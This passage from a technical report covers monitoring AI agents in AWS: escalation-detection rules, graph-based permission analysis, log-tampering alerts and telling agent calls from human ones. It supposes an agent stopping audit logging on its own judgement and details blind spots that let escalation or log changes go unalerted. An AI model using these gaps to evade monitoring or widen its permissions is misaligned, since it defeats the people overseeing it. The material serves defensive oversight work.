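| Attaches `AdministratorAccess` to its own role | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Attaches `AdministratorAccess` to `report-builder`, which it can assume | Alert | Alert | None |
| Attaches a company-written policy with the same content to its own role | Alert | None | None |
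| Writes the same permissions into its own role as an inline policy | None | None | None |

The fourth row is the most troubling. The third stage raises no alert because the names `ops-agent` and `report-builder` differ, but `ops-agent` can assume `report-builder` and so benefits just as much as in the third row. The last row needs a different rule because writing an inline policy is a separate call.

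A team could add the stages in a different order. It could stop checking the policy's name in the third stage and alert whenever a principal attaches any policy to itself, which would catch the case in the fifth row. It could also keep the second stage as an alert and use the third only to raise the severity. Neither option solves the problem in the fourth row, because the rule would need data on which roles the caller can assume.

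### Following permissions through the account

In TAC's graph, Hu and Khurshid represent every user, group, role and service as an entity. A permission flow leads from one entity to another if the second can receive the permissions of the first. The flow is enabled if it already passes permissions on, as when a user is in a group. It is disabled if it could do so only after another call, such as one that adds the user to the group.

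Templates define which calls can enable a flow. Each one lists the type of entity that permissions come from, the type they go to, and the operations that connect the two. In one template, for example, `AddUserToGroup` can create a flow from a group to a user. Hu and Khurshid wrote 219 templates after reviewing AWS's operations. About two thirds of them (149) cover delegation, in which another service makes the change. The Splunk collection had no search for this category. The rest cover code execution (42), permission requests (15), credential takeover (seven) and inheritance (six).

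As the first section described, TAC repeats one step until nothing changes. For an entity `e`, the step is:

```
new permissions of e = current permissions of e
                       ∪ current permissions of every entity
                         with an enabled flow to e
```

The process must end at a fixed point because each round can only add permissions and the number of permissions is finite. To save work, TAC ignores permissions that don't matter for escalation, keeping only the target permission and those that can enable a flow.

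An example account has three entities. The role `billing-admin` may read customer files. The Lambda function `invoice-fn` runs every hour with that role. `ops-agent` may change the function's code but must never read customer files. The flow from `billing-admin` to `invoice-fn` is enabled, and the flow from `invoice-fn` to `ops-agent` is disabled.

| Entity | Assigned permissions | First fixed point | After `ops-agent` changes the code |
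|---|---|---|---|
| `billing-admin` | Read files | Read files | Read files |
| `invoice-fn` | None | Read files | Read files |
| `ops-agent` | Change code | Change code | Change code, read files |

In the first round, `invoice-fn` receives the permission to read the files. The second round changes nothing, so propagation has reached its fixed point, and `ops-agent` does not have the forbidden permission. Then `ops-agent` calls `UpdateFunctionCode`. Because `ops-agent` now decides what the function does, the call enables the flow from `invoice-fn` to `ops-agent`. Another round of propagation gives `ops-agent` the permission to read the files.

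A monitoring program could use the same calculation as a rule:

```
before = caller's permissions at the fixed point
update the graph with the call
after  = caller's permissions at the new fixed point
alert if "after" contains a forbidden permission that "before" did not
```

This is still a fixed rule, because people choose the templates and the forbidden permissions in advance. If `invoice-fn` had a role that could only write its own log files, the same `UpdateFunctionCode` call would raise no alert, so developers could release new versions as often as they liked. The rule would also catch the fourth row in the earlier table, because a flow leads from `report-builder` to `ops-agent`.

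The list of forbidden permissions needs care. The rule raises no alert when an agent gains a permission missing from the list, and it raises a false positive when an agent gains a listed permission that it legitimately needs.

The graph must also match the account at the time of the call. A program that gets changes from CloudTrail is some minutes behind, and could check a call against outdated permissions. The formula also only adds permissions, while AWS can subtract them through the explicit denies and permissions boundaries described in the first section. A graph that left these out would contain paths that AWS would block.

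In the example, `ops-agent` already had permission to change the code, so a scan of the account could have reported the risk before the call. TAC works this way, reporting an escalation if an untrusted entity could reach a target permission through a series of calls, each of which it has permission to make by that point. Such a scan also covers changes made by other people. If an administrator gave `billing-admin` access to the payroll, `ops-agent` could reach the payroll too, although it had made no call itself.

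### How well TAC found escalation paths

Hu and Khurshid compared TAC with three older tools that search AWS configurations for escalation paths. Pacu, an attack toolkit from Rhino Security Labs, uses the 21 patterns on Rhino's list. Cloudsplaining's privilege escalation page describes its patterns in nearly the same words as Rhino does. PMapper builds a graph, but according to Hu and Khurshid, it models only how users and roles can authenticate as one another.

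The test had three sets of cases. A language model generated 500 synthetic configurations, which the researchers checked by hand. Another 31 came from IAM Vulnerable, a public practice environment whose cases have only two or three entities each. The last two were real company configurations from a cloud security startup, with escalation paths of at least five steps. These are the shares of cases that each tool missed:

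| Tool | 500 synthetic cases | 31 public cases | 2 real cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |

The public cases come from IAM Vulnerable, which began with Rhino's 21 methods; its creator, Seth Art, later added ten. Pacu missed ten of the 31 cases, as one would expect from a tool that finds only the methods on its list. All three older tools missed both real configurations, which is more worrying, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

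TAC's perfect score calls for some caution because Hu and Khurshid built the largest test set themselves, basing its cases on documented attack techniques they had also used to develop TAC's categories. The cases may also be spread unevenly across categories. According to the paper, PMapper cannot detect delegation, code execution or credential takeover, which make up 198 of the 219 templates, yet it missed only 60 of the 500 synthetic cases. Either few of those cases depend on these three categories, or PMapper can detect more than the paper reports.

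In haitmg.pl's April 2026 comparison, *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths*, the older tools rank differently. Cloudsplaining found 20 of 32 known paths and PMapper found 14. Those 32 exclude the 25 paths taken from the catalogue of one of the tools compared. The ranking evidently depends on which cases are chosen.

The main gap for anyone who wants to use TAC's method for alerts is that the test did not measure false alarms. Every case contained an escalation, so the test could not show whether a tool would report one where there was none. Hu and Khurshid argue that all four tools have perfect precision "by construction", because each reports only a concrete path whose steps the configuration allows. But such a path can be intentional. An on-call engineer may have permission to assume an emergency role with full access, and a scan that treated her as untrusted would report it. Hu and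 Khurshid also tested configurations rather than logs, so their results don't show how many alerts the method would produce in a normal working week.

Speed is less of an obstacle, since TAC took under 40 seconds on the larger real configuration, which had 251 entities and 2,826 permissions. That is fast enough to check a planned change beforehand, as Hu and Khurshid recommend, or to send an alert a few minutes after a call. It would be slow if each call had to wait for the check, unless the program could update only the affected part of the graph.

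The method misses many more cases when it has incomplete information. Hu and Khurshid built a second version of TAC for customers who don't want to share their full configuration. It uses a learned model to choose questions about whether a particular entity has a particular permission, and the customer may decline to answer. This version missed 57% of the synthetic cases with ten questions and 27% with 100. It found both real cases within 60 questions.

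Templates can also go out of date. Hu and Khurshid acknowledge that new AWS services may require new templates, although the rest of the program can stay the same. By December 2025, Datadog Security Labs had catalogued 65 escalation paths, and 27 of them (42%) were not covered by any of the open-source tools it checked. One path involves passing a role to a code interpreter on Bedrock AgentCore. Some omissions closely resemble known methods. For example, the catalogue includes a previously undocumented path through CloudFormation "stack sets", although the equivalent for ordinary stacks was on Rhino's list in 2018.

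AI may help find further paths faster. Art (2026), in *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow*, reports more than a dozen, each confirmed by a repeatable test because language models also produce attacks that don't work. Commercial products have begun to use graphs as well. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) describes one with more than 150 types of relationship between AWS resources. That figure isn't directly comparable to TAC's 219 templates, which count something different.

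## Rules for changes to logging and monitoring

Detecting privilege escalation can require a model of the whole account. Audit tampering is usually easier to detect, because most of it goes through a short list of calls with plain names such as `StopLogging`. But the calls do different kinds of damage, and some are much harder to notice than others.

### Four kinds of damage

| What suffers | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
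|---|---|---|---|
| Recording as a whole | `StopLogging`, `DeleteTrail` | `DeleteSink` | Deleting a diagnostic setting |
| The choice of events | `PutEventSelectors` | `UpdateSink` with a narrower filter | Removing log categories from a diagnostic setting |
| Stored logs | `UpdateTrail`, `PutBucketLifecycle`, `DeleteLogGroup`, `DeleteLogStream`, `DisableKey`, `ScheduleKeyDeletion` | `UpdateSink` with a new destination; shorter retention | A new destination; shorter retention |
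| Warnings to people | `StopConfigurationRecorder`, `DeleteDetector`, `DeleteAlarms` | Deleting an alerting policy | Deleting an alert rule |

Google Cloud sinks and Azure diagnostic settings send copies of log entries to a chosen destination. MITRE's *Impair Defenses*, part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, recommends monitoring changes to both, and calls to `StopLogging`, `UpdateTrail` and `DeleteTrail` on AWS. On Google Cloud, though, customers can't disable Admin Activity logs, so deleting a sink stops only the copies. MITRE also reports that the hacking group APT29 disabled auditing on Microsoft 365 accounts it targeted before stealing their emails.

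`PutEventSelectors` sets which events a trail collects. Turning off management events is harder to notice than stopping the trail, because the trail still looks active in the console. Elastic's *AWS CloudTrail Management Events Disabled via PutEventSelectors* (2026) matches a successful call if `false` appears anywhere after `includeManagementEvents` in the request. According to Elastic, infrastructure code sets `includeManagementEvents` to true when it creates a trail, so routine deployments should not match.

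The rule covers only part of the problem. Someone could leave management events on but limit the trail to calls that read, which would drop every change to the account. Elastic advises people to check for this after an alert, but the change raises no alert by itself. The rule also applies only to the older of AWS's two selector formats. The newer one has no `includeManagementEvents` field. A customer could cover all of these cases by comparing each new setting with an approved copy:

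```
the call is PutEventSelectors and it succeeded
and the new selectors differ from the approved ones
```

Someone then has to update the approved copy before each planned change.

Rules for stored logs have to check storage settings that customers also use for other data. A lifecycle rule tells S3, AWS's storage service, to delete files after a set time. Splunk's *AWS Defense Evasion PutBucketLifecycle* looks for an expiry of less than three days but, like Splunk's search for new access keys, leaves out callers working under a role. Elastic's *AWS S3 Bucket Expiration Lifecycle Configuration Added* covers those callers and any expiry period, but it doesn't check what the bucket holds, so it would flag a ten-year limit on old invoices. A customer who knows which bucket holds the logs could test for its name and flag any new expiry there.

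Logs also become unreadable if someone disables or deletes the key that encrypts them. According to AWS's *Creating a trail for your organization in the console*, routine operations such as encrypting and decrypting typically make up more than 99% of the events from AWS's encryption-key service, while calls that disable or delete keys usually account for less than 0.5%. A customer who excludes the whole service from the logs to save money therefore has no record of the calls that disable or delete keys.

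The calls in the last row of the table leave the CloudTrail log intact. `StopConfigurationRecorder` stops AWS Config, which keeps a history of how resources are set up, and Elastic's *AWS Configuration Recorder Stopped* (2020) rates the call high severity. Splunk's *AWS Defense Evasion Impair Security Services* covers several other calls, including `DeleteDetector`, which removes GuardDuty, AWS's threat detector. After such a call, an investigator can still use CloudTrail to learn what happened, but perhaps only days later, because nobody received a warning.

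### How rare the calls are

A single-record rule works well if a call's name shows what it does and people rarely have a good reason to make that call. Trail changes seem to meet both conditions. A November 2025 note in Elastic's rule repository describes the alert volume of its CloudTrail rules as "very low". Elastic now labels the StopLogging rule "Noise: Low" and calls planned suspensions rare. For comparison, the index detection.fyi shows a "Medium" label for Elastic's rule on IAM changes made with temporary credentials and a "High" label for Elastic's rule on services that assume roles.

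Elastic does not give alert counts for these labels, so we can't calculate a false positive rate from them. The labels also reflect customers in general, and an agent that manages infrastructure all day might change trails much more often than a typical administrator.

Other calls in the table are common, such as those that delete log groups. A log group is a container for logs in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, and often holds the output of ordinary programs. In the same month as the note on trails, Elastic reported false positives and "high alert volume" from three rules, including its *AWS CloudWatch Log Group Deletion* (2020). Deployment tools delete and recreate log groups, clean-up jobs remove old ones, and both may happen constantly in test accounts.

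Elastic responded by excluding calls with the user agent "AWS Internal" and calls without a source network address. This removes many calls that AWS services make on a user's behalf, but it can also remove calls that an agent caused. For example, if an agent updates a CloudFormation stack and CloudFormation then deletes a log group, the rule may raise no alert. Elastic's *AWS CloudWatch Alarm Deletion* has the same exclusions.

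Three harmless cases are a useful test of the rules for trails:

- **Account closure.** A script that empties an account before it closes may delete the trail, and the `DeleteTrail` rule will match. This happens once per account, so a person can check the alert against the closure request. A permanent exception is unnecessary.
- **Cost cutting.** An administrator may decide that a trail should collect only data events, perhaps because another trail already covers management events. According to Elastic, this is the main remaining false positive for its selector rule. The request looks the same as tampering, and only someone who knows about the decision can tell them apart.
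- **Replacement by infrastructure code.** Elastic's *AWS CloudTrail Log Updated* lists deployment pipelines, new regions and changes of encryption key as harmless causes of `UpdateTrail`. Some changes, such as a new name, may require the tool to delete the trail and create another.

For the last case, a sequence rule could wait after `DeleteTrail` and alert only if the same role has not created a new trail. This would delay the alert, as the similar rule for restarted trails does, and a new trail that recorded almost nothing would suppress it. Alerting immediately is probably better, and the person who reads the alert can look for the replacement trail.

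Even an honest mistake with these calls can leave a harmful gap in the logs. If `ops-agent` stops a trail to save money, the company loses the same records as it would in an attack. An alert on a well-meant call can therefore still be useful, so a few extra alerts are easier to justify here than for policy attachments, for example. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Disable or Modify Cloud Logs* (2025) suggests a list of roles that are allowed to change logging. Such a list would reduce alerts further, as long as no agent works under a listed role.

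### What the log misses after a stop

CloudTrail normally records the call that stops a trail, but the trail doesn't collect what comes next. Suppose a company's account has a trail that also logs file access, and that a second trail, managed from outside the account, collects only management events. `ops-agent` makes four calls:

| Time | Call | Account's own trail | 90-day event history | Outside trail |
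|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Lists the trails (`DescribeTrails`) | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| 09:02 | Stops the account's trail (`StopLogging`) | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| 09:05 | Attaches a policy to a role | Missing | Recorded | Recorded |
| 09:06 | Reads a customer file | Missing | Missing | Missing |

A sequence rule that reads only the account's own trail can't connect the stop to the policy change, because the stopped trail doesn't record the change. The rule could connect the stop to earlier calls. Elastic recommends checking whether the same identity looked up the trail's status or settings beforehand. Such a lookup is weak evidence on its own, since an administrator would also check a trail before changing it.

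The rule for the stop may therefore have only one chance to raise an alert. For a narrowed trail, Elastic advises restoring the settings immediately, then using other sources to review the gap, especially IAM changes and data access in the following 30 to 60 minutes. The event history can fill in the management events, but the management account's history doesn't include events from a company's other accounts, so an investigator has to sign in to each account separately. Nothing in the example would recover the 09:06 record.

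### A trail outside the agent's reach

The outside trail in the example could be an organisation trail, which covers all the accounts a company has grouped in AWS Organizations. The management account runs the organisation, and the others are member accounts. According to AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization*, CloudTrail places a copy of the trail in each member account. Users there can see the copy, but they can't delete it, switch its logging on or off, or change which events it collects, whatever CloudTrail permissions they have. By default, only the management account can access the bucket that holds the log files.

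An agent with full administrator rights in a member account therefore can't stop the organisation trail. But the management account can change or delete the trail, and so can a "delegated administrator", a member account that the management account has chosen to manage CloudTrail. Companies that rely on an organisation trail to prevent agents from stopping logging should keep agents out of both accounts.

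An organisation trail can also have gaps that nobody caused by tampering:

- If an account leaves the organisation, AWS deletes its copy of the trail and logs no further events there. The old log files stay in the bucket. A rule for account departures (`LeaveOrganization` and `RemoveAccountFromOrganization`) would catch this.
- AWS customers must switch on some regions before using them. If the trail's home region is one of these, a member account sends nothing to the trail until it switches on that region too.
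- CloudTrail creates the copies even if its checks fail, for example because the bucket's policy is wrong. The trail then exists, but its files may not arrive.

Many companies send log files to a separate account used only for storing logs. Someone who took over the agent's account would then need access to a second account to change the files. Elastic also recommends S3 Object Lock for log buckets, a setting that prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting files for a chosen period. With both in place, an expiry rule or a mistaken clean-up in the agent's account couldn't destroy the stored logs.

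### Checking that log files are intact

Deleting a log file from a bucket is a data event, so by default a fixed rule has no record to match. Integrity validation can reveal the loss in a different way. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes how it works:

1. CloudTrail calculates a hash for each log file it delivers. A hash is a short value that changes if anyone alters the file.
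2. Every hour, CloudTrail delivers a digest file that lists the log files from the past hour with their hashes.
3. CloudTrail signs the digest with a private key. Customers can check the signature with the matching public key but can't produce one themselves.
4. Each digest also contains the signature of the previous digest, which links them into a chain.

If someone edits a log file, its hash no longer matches the one in the digest, and if someone deletes the file, the digest still lists it. Editing the digest would invalidate its signature, and removing a digest would break the chain. The digests can also show that CloudTrail delivered no log files during a given period, so an investigator can tell whether logs are missing or were never delivered.

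Validation is on by default for new trails created in the console, according to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, and the first digest arrives within about an hour. CloudTrail creates the digests, but the customer has to run the check, and a company that never does won't learn of a deletion. AWS's command-line tool checks files only where CloudTrail delivered them, so anyone who moves the logs needs another program to check them. Validation also can't restore a deleted file, which is a good reason to keep a separate copy as well, and it can't reveal a call that the trail didn't log.

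### An alert for silence

A log can stop without any suspicious call, as the wrong bucket policy above showed. An alert for missing records would catch such failures as well as tampering. Because no record triggers it, a program has to check the log on a schedule:

```
at the end of each window of T minutes:
    n = number of records from this account
    alert if n = 0
```

The difficult part is choosing `T`. Suppose an account averages 12 records an hour at its quietest. If the calls are independent of one another, the chance of a window with no records is e^(−λ), where λ is the number of records expected in that window. The last column below assumes that the account is this quiet all year, which overstates the number of false alarms:

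| Window | Expected records (λ) | Chance of none | False alarms per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 37% | 38,700 |
| 15 minutes | 3 | 5% | 1,740 |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 0.25% | 43 |
| 45 minutes | 9 | 0.012% | 1.4 |
| 60 minutes | 12 | 0.0006% | 0.05 |

A team that can accept one or two false alarms a year might choose a 45-minute window. If the log stops just after a window begins, that window may already contain a record, so the program won't raise an alert until the end of the next one. The delay is therefore between 45 and 90 minutes, plus the time CloudTrail takes to deliver records. That is slow compared with the intrusion Brucato and Clark described, in which the attacker gained administrator access in eight minutes.

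The assumption of independent calls is also too optimistic, because scripts and agents often make many calls at once and then none for a while. If the same 12 records per hour came in bursts of six, with an average of two bursts per hour, the chance of an hour without any would be e^(−2), or 14%. The 60-minute window would then cause almost 1,200 false alarms a year instead of one every 19 years. Before choosing a window, a team should check its own logs for the longest harmless gaps.

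A better option for quiet accounts is a scheduled program that makes one harmless call every five minutes, with a second program that raises an alert when three calls in a row are missing from the log. If 1% of the calls went missing independently for harmless reasons, the chance of missing three in a row would be one in a million. With about 105,000 calls a year, that means roughly one false alarm every ten years. The alert would come within about 15 minutes of logging stopping, plus the delivery delay. In practice, a broken scheduler would miss many calls in a row, so false alarms would be more frequent, but someone would need to repair the scheduler anyway.

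The signal should be a small change, such as a new tag on an unused resource. If someone set the trail to record only read calls, a read-only signal would keep arriving even though the trail no longer recorded changes. Each account and region needs its own signal. The program that checks for these signals should run in a separate account, because an agent that could delete alarms in its own account might also delete the program.

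Even then, a trail that excludes one service would pass the test unless the signal used that service. The rule for `PutEventSelectors` is therefore still needed alongside the silence alert.

### Logs of AI model use

CloudTrail records what an agent did to the account, but not what the model read or wrote before it made the call. For models on Bedrock, customers can collect this in a separate log. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that this log is off by default and customers configure it for each account and region. Each entry contains the model, the caller's role and session name, the full request and the full response. Bodies larger than 100 KB go to S3 as separate files if the customer has set this up.

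Bedrock fills in every field except an optional set of labels, which the caller supplies. A label such as "team: finance" is therefore only the caller's claim. The session name is also only a claim, as it is in CloudTrail.

This log is harder to protect than a trail, because Bedrock can deliver it only to a destination in the same account and region. An agent with broad storage permissions there could reach the record of its own requests and responses. A company that wants a copy in a separate account has to make one itself, for example with S3 replication.

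The log also records only calls made to Bedrock's models through the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint. Calls through another endpoint, `bedrock-mantle`, don't appear in it, so an investigator who finds no entries can't conclude that nobody used a model.

A single API call can switch off or redirect Bedrock's model invocation log. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* (2026) matches successful calls to either `DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` or `PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration`. Both appear in CloudTrail, so an organisation trail can preserve the evidence even if the model log stops. Elastic labels the rule low-noise and rates it high severity because all of Elastic's rules that read Bedrock requests and responses depend on this log.

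The second call is ambiguous because customers use it both to turn logging on and to change its settings, so the rule will also flag a security team that is enabling the log for the first time. Elastic advises whoever reads the alert to check whether the company owns and monitors the new destination. A rule could instead check the destination automatically against an approved list, but it would miss a change that kept the destination and stopped recording text. Few companies should need to change these settings often, so alerting on every call is probably better.

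The model log can also help explain why an agent changed a trail. `ops-agent` might stop one because it was following a support ticket to cut logging costs, because it confused the production account with a test account, or because it decided on its own that the trail was interfering with its task. CloudTrail could contain the same `StopLogging` record in all three cases. The model log might include the text of the ticket, or show that nobody had mentioned logging. The model's explanation is weaker evidence because it can be inaccurate. If the agent uses a model from another provider, Bedrock has no record of the exchange, so the company needs logs from that provider or from the program that runs the agent.

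## Telling an AI agent's calls from a person's

Suppose Lena works under a role called `developer` and asks the AI coding assistant on her laptop to tidy up a test account. The assistant uses her credentials, so if it deletes a log group, the record names the `developer` role and Lena's session, just as if she had typed the command herself. A rule can match the deletion, but the role and session don't show whether Lena or the assistant chose it.

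This arrangement is common, according to AWS's guidance on agent access. Many coding assistants use whatever credentials the developer enters in a configuration file, and developers often enter their own administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role. Companies give those roles broad permissions because they expect people to use judgement. An agent with the same role can make thousands of calls in seconds.

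AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November 2026 that an agent should have at most the permissions of the employee it works for, as reported in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). That limits the damage an agent can do, but if the agent gets those permissions by using the employee's credentials, its records look like the employee's.

### Five marks and who sets them

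Several markers can help distinguish an AI agent's calls from a person's. One comes from an MCP server, a program that provides tools, such as cloud API calls, to an AI agent through the Model Context Protocol.

| Mark | Who sets it | Can the caller change it? |
|---|---|---|
| A role used only by the agent | An administrator creates the role, and AWS derives it from the credentials | No, but a caller with other credentials can appear under another role |
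| Session name | Whoever opens the session | Not during the session, but a new session can have a new name |
| Source identity | Whoever opens the first session, or the company's sign-in system | No, it carries over into later role sessions |
| User agent | The calling program | Yes, with every call |
| The mark of an AWS-managed MCP server | AWS | No |

Giving the agent a separate role is probably the best starting point, because the role appears in every record of the agent's calls and doesn't depend on the agent describing itself honestly. AWS recommends giving such roles narrower permissions than people have and tagging them, for example with `Usage` set to `Agent`. The tag helps a company find its agent roles, but the standard log doesn't include it, so a rule needs a list of the roles or a naming pattern. The role identifies the agent reliably only if nobody else uses it. If Lena assumes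 the agent's role to investigate a fault, her calls look like the agent's. When the agent runs on her laptop, the company also depends on her to select the right role.

The session name can separate tasks or tools under one role if the program that opens the session chooses useful names. If Lena's sign-in sets the source identity to `lena`, her own calls and her assistant's calls both carry that value, so the source identity can't separate them. It is more useful when the agent has a separate role, because the record then shows both that an agent's role made the call and which person the session traces back to.

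The user agent is the weakest sign of whether an AI agent or a person made a call, because the calling program can set it to anything. Even without deception, an AI assistant that runs AWS's command-line tool may leave the same user agent as a developer who runs it by hand.

Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, points out that the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex and Amp each store a session or thread identifier in an environment variable, a setting that the programs they start can read. He proposes recording this information in CloudTrail. The company's sign-in system would state whether a person or an agent is asking for credentials, and which agent session. A recently launched extension of AWS's trusted identity propagation would then add that statement to the log.

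The approach is weakest on a laptop, where an environment variable is only a local setting. Steele treats proving to the sign-in system whether the caller is an agent or a person as a separate problem. He assumes that agents generally don't try to hide, which is reasonable for ordinary mistakes but less so for a compromised machine.

### One call through an AWS-managed server

AWS launched four MCP servers of its own in preview in late 2025. The most general one gives agents access to more than 15,000 API operations, according to AWS's introduction to permissions for these servers. AWS adds two condition keys, which are properties that a policy can test, to each call that one of its servers passes on:

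- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true when the call comes through any AWS-managed MCP server.
- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the name of the server, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` for the general one.

A third key with a similar name, `aws:IsMcpServiceAction`, concerns permission to use the MCP server itself and doesn't apply to the calls the server passes on.

Suppose Lena's assistant reads a file from S3 through the general server:

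1. The assistant sends the request to the server, signed with Lena's credentials.
2. The server checks the signature, adds the two keys and forwards the request to S3. It still acts in her name.
3. S3 checks the request against her permissions. A policy can use the keys here to deny an agent something that Lena may do herself.
4. If the trail collects data events, CloudTrail records the call.

Going by a sample record from AWS, the main fields would look roughly like this:

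| What the field records | Field | Value for this call |
|---|---|---|
| The caller's session | `arn` | Ends in `assumed-role/developer/lena` |
| The service that passed on the call | `invokedBy` | `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` |
| The action | `eventName` | `GetObject`, the S3 call that reads a file |
| The origin of the request | `sourceIPAddress` | The MCP server's name again |
| The program that sent it | `userAgent` | The MCP server's name again |
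| The type of event | `eventCategory` | `Data` |

The principal is still Lena's session. AWS's sample doesn't show either condition key under its own name, so a log rule has to look for the server in one of three other fields. `invokedBy` is the safest choice, because a program that calls AWS directly could write the server's name into its user agent. The rule has to check the field's value, not just its presence, because CloudFormation and other services also appear in `invokedBy`.

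The `sourceIPAddress` field contains the server's name instead of the address of Lena's laptop, so a rule that looks for unfamiliar network addresses has no address to check. Some existing rules also have exceptions that could exclude an agent's calls. Elastic's rule for deleted log groups, for example, ignores calls without a source network address, so it could miss an agent's deletion if the log software doesn't treat a server name as an address.

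A bigger uncertainty is which calls CloudTrail records by default. AWS says that calls made through its MCP servers are classed as data events, which trails leave out by default. Its sample is a read of an S3 file, which is a data event anyway, so it doesn't show whether other kinds of calls are reclassified. Taken literally, the statement would also cover `AttachRolePolicy`, which is normally a management event. If so, a permission change that an agent made through the server would be missing from an ordinary trail and from the 90-day event history, and the escalation rules described earlier would have no record to match. A team can check by making a harmless change through the server, such as tagging an unused role, and looking for it in the trail and the event history.

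AWS's documentation is also unclear about direct calls. The reference page says that `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is false for them, but then says that the key is present only when an MCP server makes the call. A policy that tests for `true` works in either case, but one that tests for `false` might not match direct calls.

### When the mark is missing

The keys mark calls that come through AWS-managed servers. Agents can also reach AWS in other ways, and those calls carry neither key, so a missing key doesn't show that a person made the call. AWS says this scope is intended, and recommends narrow permissions on the underlying role because those apply however the agent reaches AWS.

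A missing mark could mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the `developer` role makes 1,000 calls in a day, 600 of them by assistants, and 400 of those 600 go through an AWS-managed server. Only those 400 calls, two thirds of the assistants' total, carry the mark. Of the 600 unmarked calls, 200 come from assistants, so anyone who attributed all unmarked calls to people would be wrong a third of the time.

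The mark doesn't prove much about intent either. If Lena dictated an exact command to her assistant, AWS would mark the call the same way as it would for a command the model generated itself. The mark shows the route a call took, which is usually good evidence that an agent was involved.

Companies that run their own MCP servers have to mark the agent's calls themselves. AWS suggests that the server attach session tags, such as `AccessType` set to `AI`, when it assumes a role. Whoever opens the session sets these tags, so the company has to trust that nobody has altered the server's code. The tags also appear only in the record of the `AssumeRole` call that opened the session, so a rule that checks a later call has to link its record to that one.

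AWS suggests connecting the two records by session name. That could fail with the name in AWS's example, `mcp-server-session`, because every session the server opens would share it. The identifier of the temporary access key is a better link, since it appears in both records and differs between sessions.

### Two rules for the same permission change

With a usable mark, a company can apply different rules to the same call. An administrator who attaches a policy to a colleague's account is usually doing her job, whereas many companies would not want an agent to change permissions at all. The two rules could look like this:

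| Test | Rule for people | Rule for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The role is not on the list of agent roles, and `invokedBy` does not name an MCP server | The role is on the list, or `invokedBy` names an MCP server |
| Action | Attaches a policy to a user, group or role | Attaches a policy to a user, group or role |
| Outcome | Success | Success or refusal |
| Policy | `AdministratorAccess` | Any |

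The rule for people is close to the second stage of the policy attachment rule in the escalation section. The rule for agents does not check for a particular policy, so it also catches policies the company wrote itself. It includes calls that AWS refuses, because an agent that tries to change permissions has misunderstood its task.

A rule that flags policy attachments would raise too many alerts to be practical if it didn't check whether the caller is an agent. If administrators attach 40 policies in a week and agents attach none, the rule would raise 40 alerts without that check and none with it. An agent whose job includes setting up new services would need a list of the policies it may attach.

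Here is what happens when different callers successfully attach a read-only policy to `maria`, assuming the log contains all four calls:

| Caller | Mark in the record | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator | None | No |
| `ops-agent` | Its own role | Yes |
| The administrator's assistant, through an AWS-managed server | `invokedBy` | Yes |
| The administrator's assistant, by another route | None | No |

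The last row is a miss because the assistant falls under the looser rule. Giving the assistant its own role would fix this. Requiring a second factor at sign-in would not help, because it only proves that a person was present when the session began, and the assistant could make every call after that.

A company could also reverse the default and apply the strict rule to everyone except a few roles that agents can't use. It would then get more false alarms about people's calls, but a forgotten agent would no longer count as an administrator.

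### When someone else has the agent's credentials

Even when an agent has its own role, an investigator can misjudge the source of a call. On Bedrock AgentCore, the role belongs to the environment the agent runs in. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* notes that all code in that environment takes on the role's identity. A call under the role might come from the model's decision, ordinary program code around the model, or an intruder.

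Zenity Labs, a security research group, found a case of the last kind. According to SC Media, an attacker could obtain one agent's temporary credentials and use them to reach other agents in the same account and region. The default role had far more permissions than one agent needed. The attacker could read the other agents' source code and the user sessions and conversations stored in their memory.

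Zenity told AWS about this in December 2025. By February 2026, AWS had changed how AgentCore protects the credentials, but the excessive permissions remained until at least September. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, separately found that someone who controlled one agent could access other agents' memories and every code interpreter. After Unit 42's report, AWS added a warning that the default roles are for development and testing.

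In the case Zenity described, a CloudTrail record would correctly show the first agent's role, but not that someone else was using it. Credentials taken in other ways would cause the same problem. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported flaws in AgentCore's software development kit that could also let attackers reach AWS credentials.

A fixed rule could still catch some of this by checking whether the role and the resource belong together:

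```
the caller is an agent's role
and the call reads the memory of an agent
and that memory is not on the list for this role
```

This rule can be applied without knowing who is behind the call, because no agent should read another agent's memory without permission. It requires an up-to-date list, a separate role for each agent and a log that includes the relevant data events.

### Identities for individual agents

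AWS is working on a more precise way to tell apart agents that share a role. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview in which AWS gives each agent or program its own verifiable identity, based on information from the service that runs it. Companies can use the identity in policies and see it in CloudTrail. The preview covers AgentCore and EKS, AWS's service for running software in containers, so it wouldn't help with an assistant on Lena's laptop.

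In December 2026 AWS also announced IAM for Agents, which will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). A day later, it was still unclear how these identities would relate to existing roles, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), which adds that an agent under a broad role keeps that role's access regardless of its identity. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that companies with agents on several clouds need to govern them all together, and that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved this yet.

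## Blocking a call, asking for approval, or alerting afterwards

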